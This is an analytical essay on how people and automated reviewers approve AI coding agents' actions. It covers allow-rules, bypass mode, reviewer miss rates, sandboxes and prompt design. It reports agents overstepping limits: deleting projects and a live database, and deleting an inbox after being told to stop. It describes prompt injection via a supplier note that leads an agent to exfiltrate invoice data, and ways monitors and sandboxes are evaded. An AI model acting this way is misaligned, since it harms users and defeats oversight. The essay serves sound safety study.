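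| Allow-rule | Any command that fits a pattern the user has written | 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had one for shell commands in June 2026 |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions and 13.4% of interactive Kiro command-line sessions started this way |
| Automated reviewer | Whatever the software judges to be safe | The default in Claude Code, optional in Kiro and Codex |

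The Claude Code figures come from Anthropic, and the Kiro figure comes from one week of data that Giri and Raina analysed. The 62 percent is hard to interpret because it groups people who once clicked "don't ask again" with people who never see a prompt.

The "Don't ask again" option appears on the prompt itself, when the user is thinking about a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces an example from Codex in which a user had asked to replace one word in one file. The prompt included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that rewrites files in place. Choosing it would also have approved later edits to other files.

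Allow-rules can be narrow or very broad. The rule "npm test" covers only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule for any command that begins with "python" looks similar but permits almost anything, because it does not check what the program does. A Python command can delete a folder, read a file of passwords, send it to another computer or start any other program, including one that would normally need approval. Developers probably write such rules because agents run Python constantly, with a different file or option each time, and a narrower rule would seldom match the next request.

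Broad rules are common. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have a rule for Python or a similar language. If these are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of only the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users still have such a broad rule. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

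According to Kiro's makers, each prompt made sense on its own, but the interruptions added up over a long task, and many users eventually turned on "trust-all-tools", Kiro's bypass mode. The mode appeals to users because one decision replaces hundreds. Turning it on isn't necessarily careless, since some bypass sessions presumably run in an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage. Neither company's figure separates those sessions from ones on a developer's main computer.

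A blanket approval can also outlast the reason for it. In one case from the file-damage study, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so it could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Allowing deletions made sense for the clean-up, but nothing prompted the user to reconsider the setting afterward.

### Eighty of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents the largest public collection of such cases, with 290 reports about agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from pages where users report software problems. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The researchers classified the first 100 by hand, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

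Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28 percent. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40 percent involved a permanent loss, such as personal documents with no backup or work not yet saved to the project's history.

The 28 percent doesn't measure how dangerous automatic approval is. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, so these sessions should produce about a quarter of the reports even if they are no riskier than others. But the two figures cover different products and periods. People who lose files may not mention which mode they were using, and those who knowingly turned off the prompts may be less likely to complain in public. A fair comparison would need the number of sessions in each mode and the number in each that ended in damage.

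Agents also damage files when blanket approval does not contribute, as in the other 210 reports. The model's behaviour was a factor in 168 of all 290 reports, and the agent software's safeguards failed or fell short in 218, with many reports counted under both. In one report, a wrongly formatted command wiped an entire drive. A user who read every prompt might have missed the error because it was in the quotation marks.

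### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer is meant to give people the convenience of bypass mode without leaving every action unchecked. OpenAI released one for Codex in April 2026, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present it as an alternative to frequent approval on the one hand and no oversight on the other. Anthropic had introduced its version, called auto mode, a month earlier. By Anthropic's account, an action in Claude Code passes through several steps:

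1. The user's own rules apply first. Claude Code sets aside broad ones, such as a rule for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the review. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project mostly go ahead without review, since a developer can inspect and undo such edits later.
3. For everything else, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking.
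4. If it flags the action, the model considers the same evidence again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.

The reviewer has to judge separately whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The reviewer is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those could sway it towards a bad decision. It therefore checks the action against the original request, which the barcode scan in Pablo Garcia's case did not do.

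When the reviewer blocks something, Claude Code normally notifies the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. The user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or when one of the user's own rules requires one. Besides approving or blocking an action, Kiro's reviewer can refer it to the user when uncertain. Kiro also resumes prompting the user after three blocked steps in a row.

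Amazon tried the Kiro reviewer on its own staff before releasing it in November 2026. Giri and Raina report that rules settled about 70 percent of actions and the reviewer handled the rest. It approved roughly 97 percent of those, sent about 2 percent to the user and blocked under 1 percent. The reviewer therefore referred about six in every 1,000 of the agent's actions to a person, compared with about 158 in every 1,000 before, though among a different set of users.

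The reviewer's 97 percent approval rate matches that of Kiro's users, but neither rate measures how careful the approver was. Amazon has not published how many harmful actions its reviewer misses.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of the unauthorised ones.

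Those results depend heavily on the second judgement, which reconsiders the actions flagged by the first. The quick first judgement missed only 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions but flagged 8.5 percent of the ordinary ones. The second cut false refusals about twentyfold but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic chose to accept more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, as a tired developer does.

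In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The 17 percent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

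Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and let 17 through. It would also block about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. If each block produced a prompt, users would soon learn to click through them, which is a good reason to send blocks back to the agent instead. The low share of justified blocks also weakens one of Anthropic's favourable examples. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions contained a block, and Anthropic calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". Without a count of how many blocked actions were harmful, the figure is evidence only that the reviewer intervenes.

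Published tests of deliberate attacks are stronger evidence for the safety of Anthropic's agent than for the effectiveness of its reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions planted in outside content to make an agent harm its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without a reviewer, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09 percent. If three models each faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

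In Codex, 19 percent of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8 percent with automatic review. The reviewer may not account for the whole difference, because full access also removes Codex's sandbox. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

### Were sessions with a reviewer safer?

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, because test sets can't show what happens in everyday use. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm at that level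 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

This is the only published comparison of real use, and its result is what one would expect if many people approve without reading. But it doesn't show that the reviewer prevented the harm, because the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

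The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the published gap could appear even if both modes were equally dangerous. Suppose there were equal numbers of manual and auto-mode sessions, and 63 in each group caused serious harm and were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the manual rate would be 6.3 percent. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because the agent did more in each one, the auto-mode rate would be 2.4 percent. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what causes a flag.

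Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems, the kind of work in which an error scores 7 or more. Developers who followed that advice would have made manual approval look worse by using it for the riskiest jobs.

Some sessions counted as "manual" may also have involved few real approvals. About half of command-line users had written a shell allow-rule, and many of those rules permitted nearly everything. Unless Anthropic excluded sessions with such rules, it was partly comparing an automated reviewer with no reviewer. On the other hand, auto-mode sessions tend to run longer, giving the agent more chances to do harm, which would make the automated reviewer look worse than it is.

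Anthropic could settle most of this by randomly assigning the starting mode to users who had expressed no preference and counting serious harm across all sessions. It had a natural opportunity to do this when it changed the default in August 2026.

### What the products do by default

Vendors differ on whether a person or an automated reviewer should approve actions by default. In Claude Code, auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law start with manual approval instead. In October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individuals and small teams. Its own staff had already switched, and one employee told Willison that "almost every single person uses auto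 mode".

OpenAI is more cautious about who approves but requires approval for fewer actions. Its *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex starts without internet access and usually works only on the current project's files. In the standard interactive setting, Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond those limits. The user reviews these requests by default but can choose automatic review instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this option changes who answers the request but doesn't widen the limits.

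Kiro's reviewer is off by default and available only to paying customers, and Amazon charges each review to the customer's plan. Among the other agents that the file-damage study compared, Cursor and OpenCode edited project files without asking, while Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's Copilot asked first.

The default matters more here than in most software because so many users never change it. Claude Code also steers people towards its default. A user who chose manual approval may see the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" on a prompt for a shell command, so one click can both approve that command and give up the prompts that would have followed.

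### One reviewer for everyone

Whether switching makes someone safer depends on what they were doing before. For the quarter of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, a reviewer that catches more than 80 percent of overreaching actions is much safer than no reviewer. Switching is probably safer for inattentive approvers too, since the 1,053 testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the software did. But someone who reads and understands every prompt may be less safe after switching. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a person, and says it is no substitute for careful review of critical systems.

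The reviewer's main advantage is that, unlike the testers, it did no worse as sessions went on. The vendor can also fix a weakness in the reviewer for everyone at once, which nobody can do for habituation. After the safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, Anthropic changed it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The same uniformity is a risk, because a weakness in a shared reviewer affects every user until somebody finds it. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent try to delete the same important folder in 10,000 projects. If each developer independently had even a 14 percent chance of refusing, the chance that the first fifty would all approve is less than one in 1,000, and one complaint might be enough to warn the rest. A shared reviewer would probably recognise the command and block it everywhere, but if it didn't, it could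 approve the deletion in all 10,000 projects without a single refusal to alert anyone. A shared reviewer could therefore make the average loss much smaller but the worst case much larger.

This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because people's errors are not independent either. Developers who see the same uninformative line of code tend to misjudge it in the same way. The reviewer's decisions also vary with what each user has asked for. Still, the number of separate judgements is shrinking. Claude Code's reviewer is by default a Claude model that checks the work of another Claude model, and Amazon's reviewer for Kiro currently runs on an Anthropic model too. Two models from one company may miss the same problems, and a single flaw could affect customers of both products.

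Automatic review also makes it more likely that nobody is there to watch the agent or interrupt it. Anthropic promotes auto mode for tasks that last hours, and the self-driving company Nuro uses it for research agents that work overnight and deliver finished code in the morning. In March, an unattended Claude Code run ended if the reviewer blocked too many actions. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent carry on. When someone is present and gets a prompt, they might pay attention because prompts are rare, as Norman's account of surprise suggests. But they may have spent the past hour on something else and know little about what the agent has been doing.

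Even explicit instructions can disappear during a long session. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", Claude Code's reviewer is supposed to block any deployment until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, and the program sometimes condenses a long conversation to save space. If the instruction is removed, the reviewer may no longer block deployments. The file-damage study found 28 reports in which an agent had lost an instruction this way. Anthropic therefore advises users who want a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

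Finally, the vendor decides what counts as dangerous. Users can add rules and name the services they trust, but most will presumably keep the defaults, which can change. In March 2026 the default rules blocked an agent from sending code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that the whole team builds on. The current documentation lists this as allowed by default, although the reviewer still checks the code for secrets and the project can impose its own restrictions. Either policy is defensible, but a team that relied on the March default would have to notice the change before it could add a rule requiring a person to approve every change to its main branch.

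Publishing the standard makes such changes easier to spot. Claude Code can print its full list of default rules, and OpenAI keeps its reviewer's default policy in Codex's public source code. OpenAI also lets companies replace part of that policy with their own, which takes precedence over an individual developer's. If a user overrides a refusal, the reviewer takes the override into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let the user authorize the action.

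## Which changes keep an approver attentive?

Some decisions still reach a person when there is an automated reviewer. Designers can try to keep that person attentive by asking less often, putting better information in the prompt, making approval take some effort, or changing the rest of the person's job.

### Limits in place of prompts

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program. In Claude Code, it limits which files the agent's commands can touch and which network addresses they can reach. Commands that stay within those limits can run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use. At that rate, the developer who approved forty commands in an afternoon would have seen six or seven prompts.

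That figure counts interruptions, so it doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. But much of a sandbox's protection doesn't depend on attention. If the sandbox blocks access to a folder of passwords, a command that tries to read it will fail, however careless the developer is.

A sandbox protects only what lies outside it. If the customer's data in the opening example was in the project folder, a sandboxed agent could have deleted it without asking anyone. Limits can also be too broad. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the coding agent Replit was able to delete a live database in July 2025 because its sandbox gave it write access to live systems during development work. Users also widen the limits each time they click "always allow", and the review found no product with a principled way to narrow them again.

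In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had put more engineering effort into containment than into any other safeguard, and that many of its most surprising security failures had still involved containment. Some involved network routes that the sandbox deliberately left open, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). An agent that may send data to an approved website could leak a secret there without violating any of the sandbox's restrictions.

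Undo can reverse some of the damage that a sandbox allows. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. This is approval by exception, so an inattentive user lets everything through, which is acceptable only if the undo works. That can depend on keeping backups where the agent can't delete them, as Alexey Grigorev found when his snapshots disappeared along with his database.

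Designers could then reserve prompts for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are irreversible, and the only harmful action is one of those 50. Asking only about the 50 raises the share of prompts that involve a harmful action from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. If a harmful action would cost $1,000 and reading exposes half of the harmful ones, reading a prompt is worth $10 instead of $0.50, for the same 33 cents of the developer's time.

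People should also detect more harmful requests when such requests are more common, as they did with targets in visual search experiments. Direct evidence from approval prompts is less encouraging. Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with eighteen, and Windows users approved about as many prompts after Microsoft reduced their number. The software also has to identify which actions are irreversible, which is difficult when a command only runs a file whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

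### When should an agent stop for a check?

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When something went wrong, most people noticed the wrong result, searched the agent's steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

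The rule that Zhou and colleagues propose is to place checks where they minimise the total time a user can expect to spend. For each possible position of the next check, their model adds up

time to confirm + (chance of an error × time to find, correct and redo it) + expected time for the rest of the task

The middle term averages over every step at which the first error might have occurred. The calculation starts from the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point in the task.

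An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 60 percent of the time. If the user checks the work after the fifth step, they never have to search or redo more than five steps. Checks should be closer together when the agent is unreliable or its steps take a long time to redo, and further apart when checking is slow.

In a test with simulated agents, 48 people worked on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, using the model's schedule of checks in some trials and a single check at the end in others. The model's schedule reduced average completion time by 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the schedule with approval of every step or with checks at regular intervals, so the result is good evidence for having some checks along the way but weaker evidence that the model puts them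 in the best places.

The model also assumes that people always recognise an error when they check, but participants in the researchers' preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model does not account for approval fatigue either. If each extra check made people less careful at the others, the best schedule would probably have fewer checks than the model recommends.

A bigger problem for dangerous actions is that the model's checks come after the agent has acted, on the assumption that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file, the user who finds out at the next check can't recover it by having the agent redo the step. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand, even if the next scheduled one is five steps away.

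### Plans and consequences

Approving a plan can replace dozens of prompts about single steps, and Claude Code users reject plans much more often than commands. But the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. That trust is risky because the most frequent error in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it took. In one case, the agent listed selecting July 4, but the screen showed July 9.

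Plan approval is therefore safest when something else keeps the agent to the plan, or when the user also reviews the result. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes for review together. This works for file edits, which the user can still reject, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

A prompt can also mislead by showing only the latest step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful reader of the prompt would have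 no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt for requests like this one. Each of 80 volunteers used one kind and made twelve decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The simplest prompt briefly described the action, and the second added the exact details of the command. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but a sentence above the buttons stated the consequence, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

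| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another eight percentage points compared with the log, but the margin of error runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Stating the consequence did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each case.

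The better prompts had two drawbacks. People took about twice as long with the stated consequence as with the short description, and they refused slightly more harmless requests, 17 of 120 instead of 10. The second difference could be chance. If it were real, and one request in a thousand were harmful, people would refuse nearly 60 more harmless requests per 1,000 prompts, while their chance of catching the harmful one would rise by about 31 percentage points. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so it couldn't show whether people would keep reading the stated consequence after hundreds of harmless requests.

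The prompt also has to describe the consequences correctly. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which others, and it detected 89 percent of 120 violations. If it misses one, the prompt may falsely reassure the approver about the consequences, much as the barcode scan reassured Pablo Garcia's nurse. When the monitor could block actions without a human decision, one agent's rate of completed violations fell from 43 percent to 5 percent. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software handle clear cases and sending people the ones where it lacks evidence, with a statement of what is missing.

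### Rules that put off the decision

Users could also set permissions before the agent starts. In Yan's August 2026 study of a simulated day with an AI assistant, 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked 40 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 percent for those who had to approve every action. The adjusted difference was 20 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8 to 32. The rules did not reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included.

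The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". "Ask" is less cautious than it looks, because participants often said yes when prompted. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt.

People with rules approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, while those who saw every action approved 40 percent. Part of this gap may come from selection, because the strictest participants may have chosen "never" and so not seen prompts for those actions. Selection can't explain why people with rules blocked fewer unwanted actions overall, though, since that total includes everything "never" blocked. These people may have felt that they had already dealt with the risks when they set the rules, but Yan's study couldn't test this.

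Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The result was similar among those assigned at random, with a difference of 25 points, but only 16 of them were in the rules group.

A firm "never" rule can work well. Both of the assistant's attempts to read private information were unwanted, so the rule would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate request. Only 10 of the 35 chose it, perhaps because they couldn't know that no legitimate request would come. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on what people do, such as always allowing messages to one recipient after the user has approved several.

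A rule also needs software to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Many products let users write policies in ordinary language, which the agent then interprets. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

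### Making people handle the important words

Most prompts take one click to approve. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested designs that made people wait or do something before approving, in *Your Attention Please*. In their first experiment, online workers thought they were reviewing games. One website, which the researchers secretly ran, showed what looked like a Windows request to install a Microsoft plug-in. Some people saw the genuine publisher's name, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft".

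With an ordinary dialog box, 63 percent of people installed the genuine software and 61 percent installed the fake, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the name first, 60 percent installed the genuine software but only 32 percent installed the fake. Retyping therefore helped people tell the two apart and did not just discourage them from installing software.

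Forcing people to read can correct inattention, but not poor judgement. Of the 31 people who retyped the false name and still installed the software, 23 had noticed the name well enough to pick it out from a list afterwards. Some participants in earlier trials said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Jef Raskin's objection, that a person can concentrate on the typing and never reconsider the decision, may also apply to some of the 23.

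Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested the designs in their repetition experiment, in which the text of a familiar box suddenly changed. With boxes that people could dismiss freely, at most 20 percent noticed the change immediately. With the five designs that imposed a delay or an action, between 44 and 74 percent did, and retyping worked best.

Everyone in that experiment had seen many repetitions, so the designs might have raised attention from the start without slowing its decline. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that had seen only a few repetitions. More repetition made people less likely to notice the change with the plain box and with some of the designs that made them wait. Repetition made no difference with the two designs that required people to interact with the text itself.

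The retyping result is the best evidence that any change to a prompt can resist habituation. Varying a warning's appearance only slowed the decline in attention. However, the retyping test repeated its prompts over minutes, not months, and nobody's files or money depended on the answer. Regular users might learn to retype a name as automatically as they type a password.

The designs also take time. Even after people had learned to swipe the mouse across the text, doing so added three or four seconds per prompt, which would come to two or three minutes over forty prompts. Simply making people wait longer is less useful. When the researchers lengthened one delay by five seconds, people granted fewer harmless requests as well as fewer suspicious ones.

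The text that approvers have to retype must also reveal the danger. Retyping a folder's name might stop a developer from deleting the wrong folder, but retyping "python3 setup.py" would not stop them from running harmful code, because that code isn't in the command itself.

### A number that a thief can't show you

Number matching solves a related problem in logins. Many companies send a prompt to an employee's phone when someone enters the employee's password. A thief who has the password can trigger one prompt after another, and Dark Reading reported that users were approving them by mistake or just to make them stop. With number matching, the user has to type a number from the login screen into the phone. As TechRadar explains, people therefore can't approve a login unless they can see that screen, and when a thief is logging in, the number is on the thief's screen.

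Microsoft made number matching compulsory for login prompts in its Authenticator app from 8 May 2023. *Implementing Number Matching*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends it as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods. A thief could still phone the employee, pretend to be technical support and read out the number.

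Number matching is effective because a reflexive tap is no longer enough to approve a login, and an employee who didn't start the login doesn't have the number to enter. A number on an AI agent's prompt wouldn't give the same protection, because the developer's own agent generates both harmful and harmless requests and the developer would see the number either way. A closer equivalent would require the approver to supply something they know independently, such as which folder they meant to delete. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

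### The hard stop that delayed treatment

A hard stop blocks an action outright instead of asking for confirmation. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a slightly weaker version in hospital prescribing software, in a trial published in 2010. Their alert appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic that Pablo Garcia received in his overdose, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. To override the block, clinicians had to certify that the patient needed both drugs, using a method that Penn Medicine describes as deliberately inconvenient.

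The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' existing procedure, which involved a pharmacist. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 percent of the new alerts, compared with 14 percent under the existing procedure. The ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so sure to work that withholding it from the other group would be wrong.

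The same board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the new-alert group had not received a drug when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed.

The trial measured whether clinicians backed down but didn't assess whether that was the right decision. About 300 patients a year at two of the university's hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, and Strom said this was sometimes the correct treatment, for instance for some patients with HIV. An alert that makes every clinician back down will prevent some bleeding but also keep some patients from getting drugs they need. The published figures don't include how many cases of bleeding the new alert prevented, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

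The delays were unusual among studies of prescribing alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It noted one other worrying result, a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic use in heart surgery.

After the trial, the hospitals had a pharmacist call the clinician whenever someone ordered both drugs. A call costs more than an on-screen alert, but the pharmacist can ask why the patient needs the combination and agree immediately if the reason is good. Pablo Garcia's nurse also needed a person to discuss the order with.

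### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that better prompts will not be enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The longer people rely on an automated system, the less they practise the work and the less they know what the system is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation", and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents.

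If a company trains an agent using users' approvals as a sign of success, careless approvals will reward work that merely looks good. The agent may then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would encourage more careless approvals.

Their remedies include changes to the approver's job:

- **Rotation:** People move between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, and take compulsory breaks.
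- **Separated roles:** The person who approves an action is not someone who benefits from its approval.
- **Practice without AI:** People regularly do the underlying work themselves, so that they can still recognise a mistake.

They also want employers to stop rewarding approvers for volume and to use planted test items to find out when someone needs a break or more training.

The short-term part of the claim, that attention falls as prompts accumulate, has good support from the experiments on warnings. The evidence for the long-term part, that overseeing erodes skill, is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on loss of skill in other kinds of automated work, and early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. But the essay writers were handing over a task, not checking an agent's work. The feedback loop that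 Mitchell and colleagues propose is a hypothesis, and they argue for a research programme but do not test their remedies.

Skill seems to matter for oversight. In a laboratory study of hidden defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more defects than beginners did. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that using agents quickly erodes skill, though a sample of 36 people is too small to rule this out. A proper test would assign some developers to supervise agents for several months and others to write code themselves, then give both groups the same faulty work to review.

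Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions, often partway through a long plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point shows that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

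How much each remedy helps also depends on which cause it addresses. Rotation should help with tiredness, and with habituation if the next task uses different prompts. Moving someone to another agent with the same approval box may help little, because habituation spreads between things that look alike. A night's rest did not fully restore attention in the scanner experiment either.

Separating the roles of developer and approver addresses incentives. The developer in the opening example wants the task finished, so a colleague with no stake in it might be stricter. The colleague would also know less about the task and would need time to understand each request. A large company could arrange this for changes to live systems, but a developer working alone has nobody else to review the prompts.

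### What would suit a strike approval?

No published trial has tested these remedies on people who approve strikes. The case for using them there depends on evidence from other fields and on how much time the approver has.

A Patriot crew that believes a missile is seconds away has no time to retype a target's description or wait for a second opinion, and a hard stop could kill the crew if the missile is real. Most of the useful changes have to be made earlier. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed working identification codes, a direct link to headquarters and practice with false alarms. Limits set in advance, such as protected corridors for returning aircraft, could work like a sandbox if the aircraft stay in them and the crews have up-to-date information. The closest equivalent to an undo button is for the crew to abort its own missile in flight, which it has a few seconds at most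 to do.

Planned strikes on fixed sites leave room for more checks. Software could block a target until someone has examined a recent image, whereas before the Minab strike it reportedly only warned that the intelligence was out of date. As with number matching, a click should not be enough. The reviewer could have to describe what the new image shows before seeing the old database entry, which would make it harder to simply repeat what the entry says. The final prompt could state how old the evidence is and which civilians are likely to be nearby. The officer who approves the strike should not also be responsible for the number of targets.

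These steps would take time, and the prescribing trial is a warning that delay can also do harm. A block would need a fast override, preferably a call to someone with independent information and the authority to release the target. When the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, waiting a few hours will usually do little harm.

The hardest cases are targets that emerge during the fighting, as thousands did in Iran. A rocket launcher about to fire may justify a shorter check, because people could die during a longer one. The case for a shorter check is weaker for a parked vehicle that might drive away, since waiting may only mean losing the chance to hit it. Commanders would have to write that distinction into the procedure before the fighting starts, or officers under pressure could treat every target as urgent.

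## How can an auditor tell a decision from a reflex, and what does the law require?

To check whether any of these remedies has made approvers more careful, an auditor usually starts with the log of sign-offs. But the approval rate is nearly useless when harmful requests are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent and one who reads nothing approves 100 percent.

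A quota of refusals wouldn't help the auditor. A reviewer who refuses ten of 10,000 requests at random has the same 99.9 percent approval rate as a perfect reviewer who refuses only the ten harmful ones, but has about a 1 percent chance of stopping even one of them. To tell the two reviewers apart, the auditor has to know which requests were harmful, and in ordinary work nobody has a list of those.

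### What a log can prove

Review time is stronger evidence of a reflex than of a decision. Most adults need about 25 seconds to read 100 words, so someone who approves a 100-word prompt after two seconds can't have read it all. They may still have recognised a familiar request and been right to approve it. Someone who took 25 seconds may have read every word or been doing something else. In Yan's simulated day with an AI assistant, people who spent 12 seconds on each prompt blocked slightly fewer unwanted actions than those who spent 8.

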